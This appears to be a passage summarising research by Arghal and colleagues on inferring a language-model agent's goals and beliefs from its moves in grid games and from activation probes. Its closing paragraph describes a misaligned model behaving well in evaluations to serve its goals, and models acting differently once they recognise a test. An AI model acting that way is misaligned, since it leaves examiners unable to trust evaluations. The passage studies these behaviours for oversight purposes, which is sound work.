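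On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a different goal. Chance may explain part of this figure, because a random move is optimal on a given map at least a quarter of the time. Overall, the real grid predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did, at 87% against 82.5%. The results also do not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations at a single layer, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the alteration covered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

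In the behavioural tests, when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. An observer fitting a reward to these moves would conclude that the agent values keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the goal in the prompt.

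In a competitive game, a probe could in principle estimate what an agent expects its opponent to do. The observer could then use that expected strategy in the QRE equations instead of the opponent's actual one, which would help when players misjudge each other. None of the competitive experiments described here tried this.

Internal evidence may also help when a model can recognise tests. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals could behave well in an evaluation because doing so serves those goals, much as the poacher gained from posing as another type. Even without deception, if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the examiner's queries don't show how it behaves in deployment. More queries of the same kind only make the estimate of its test behaviour more precise.
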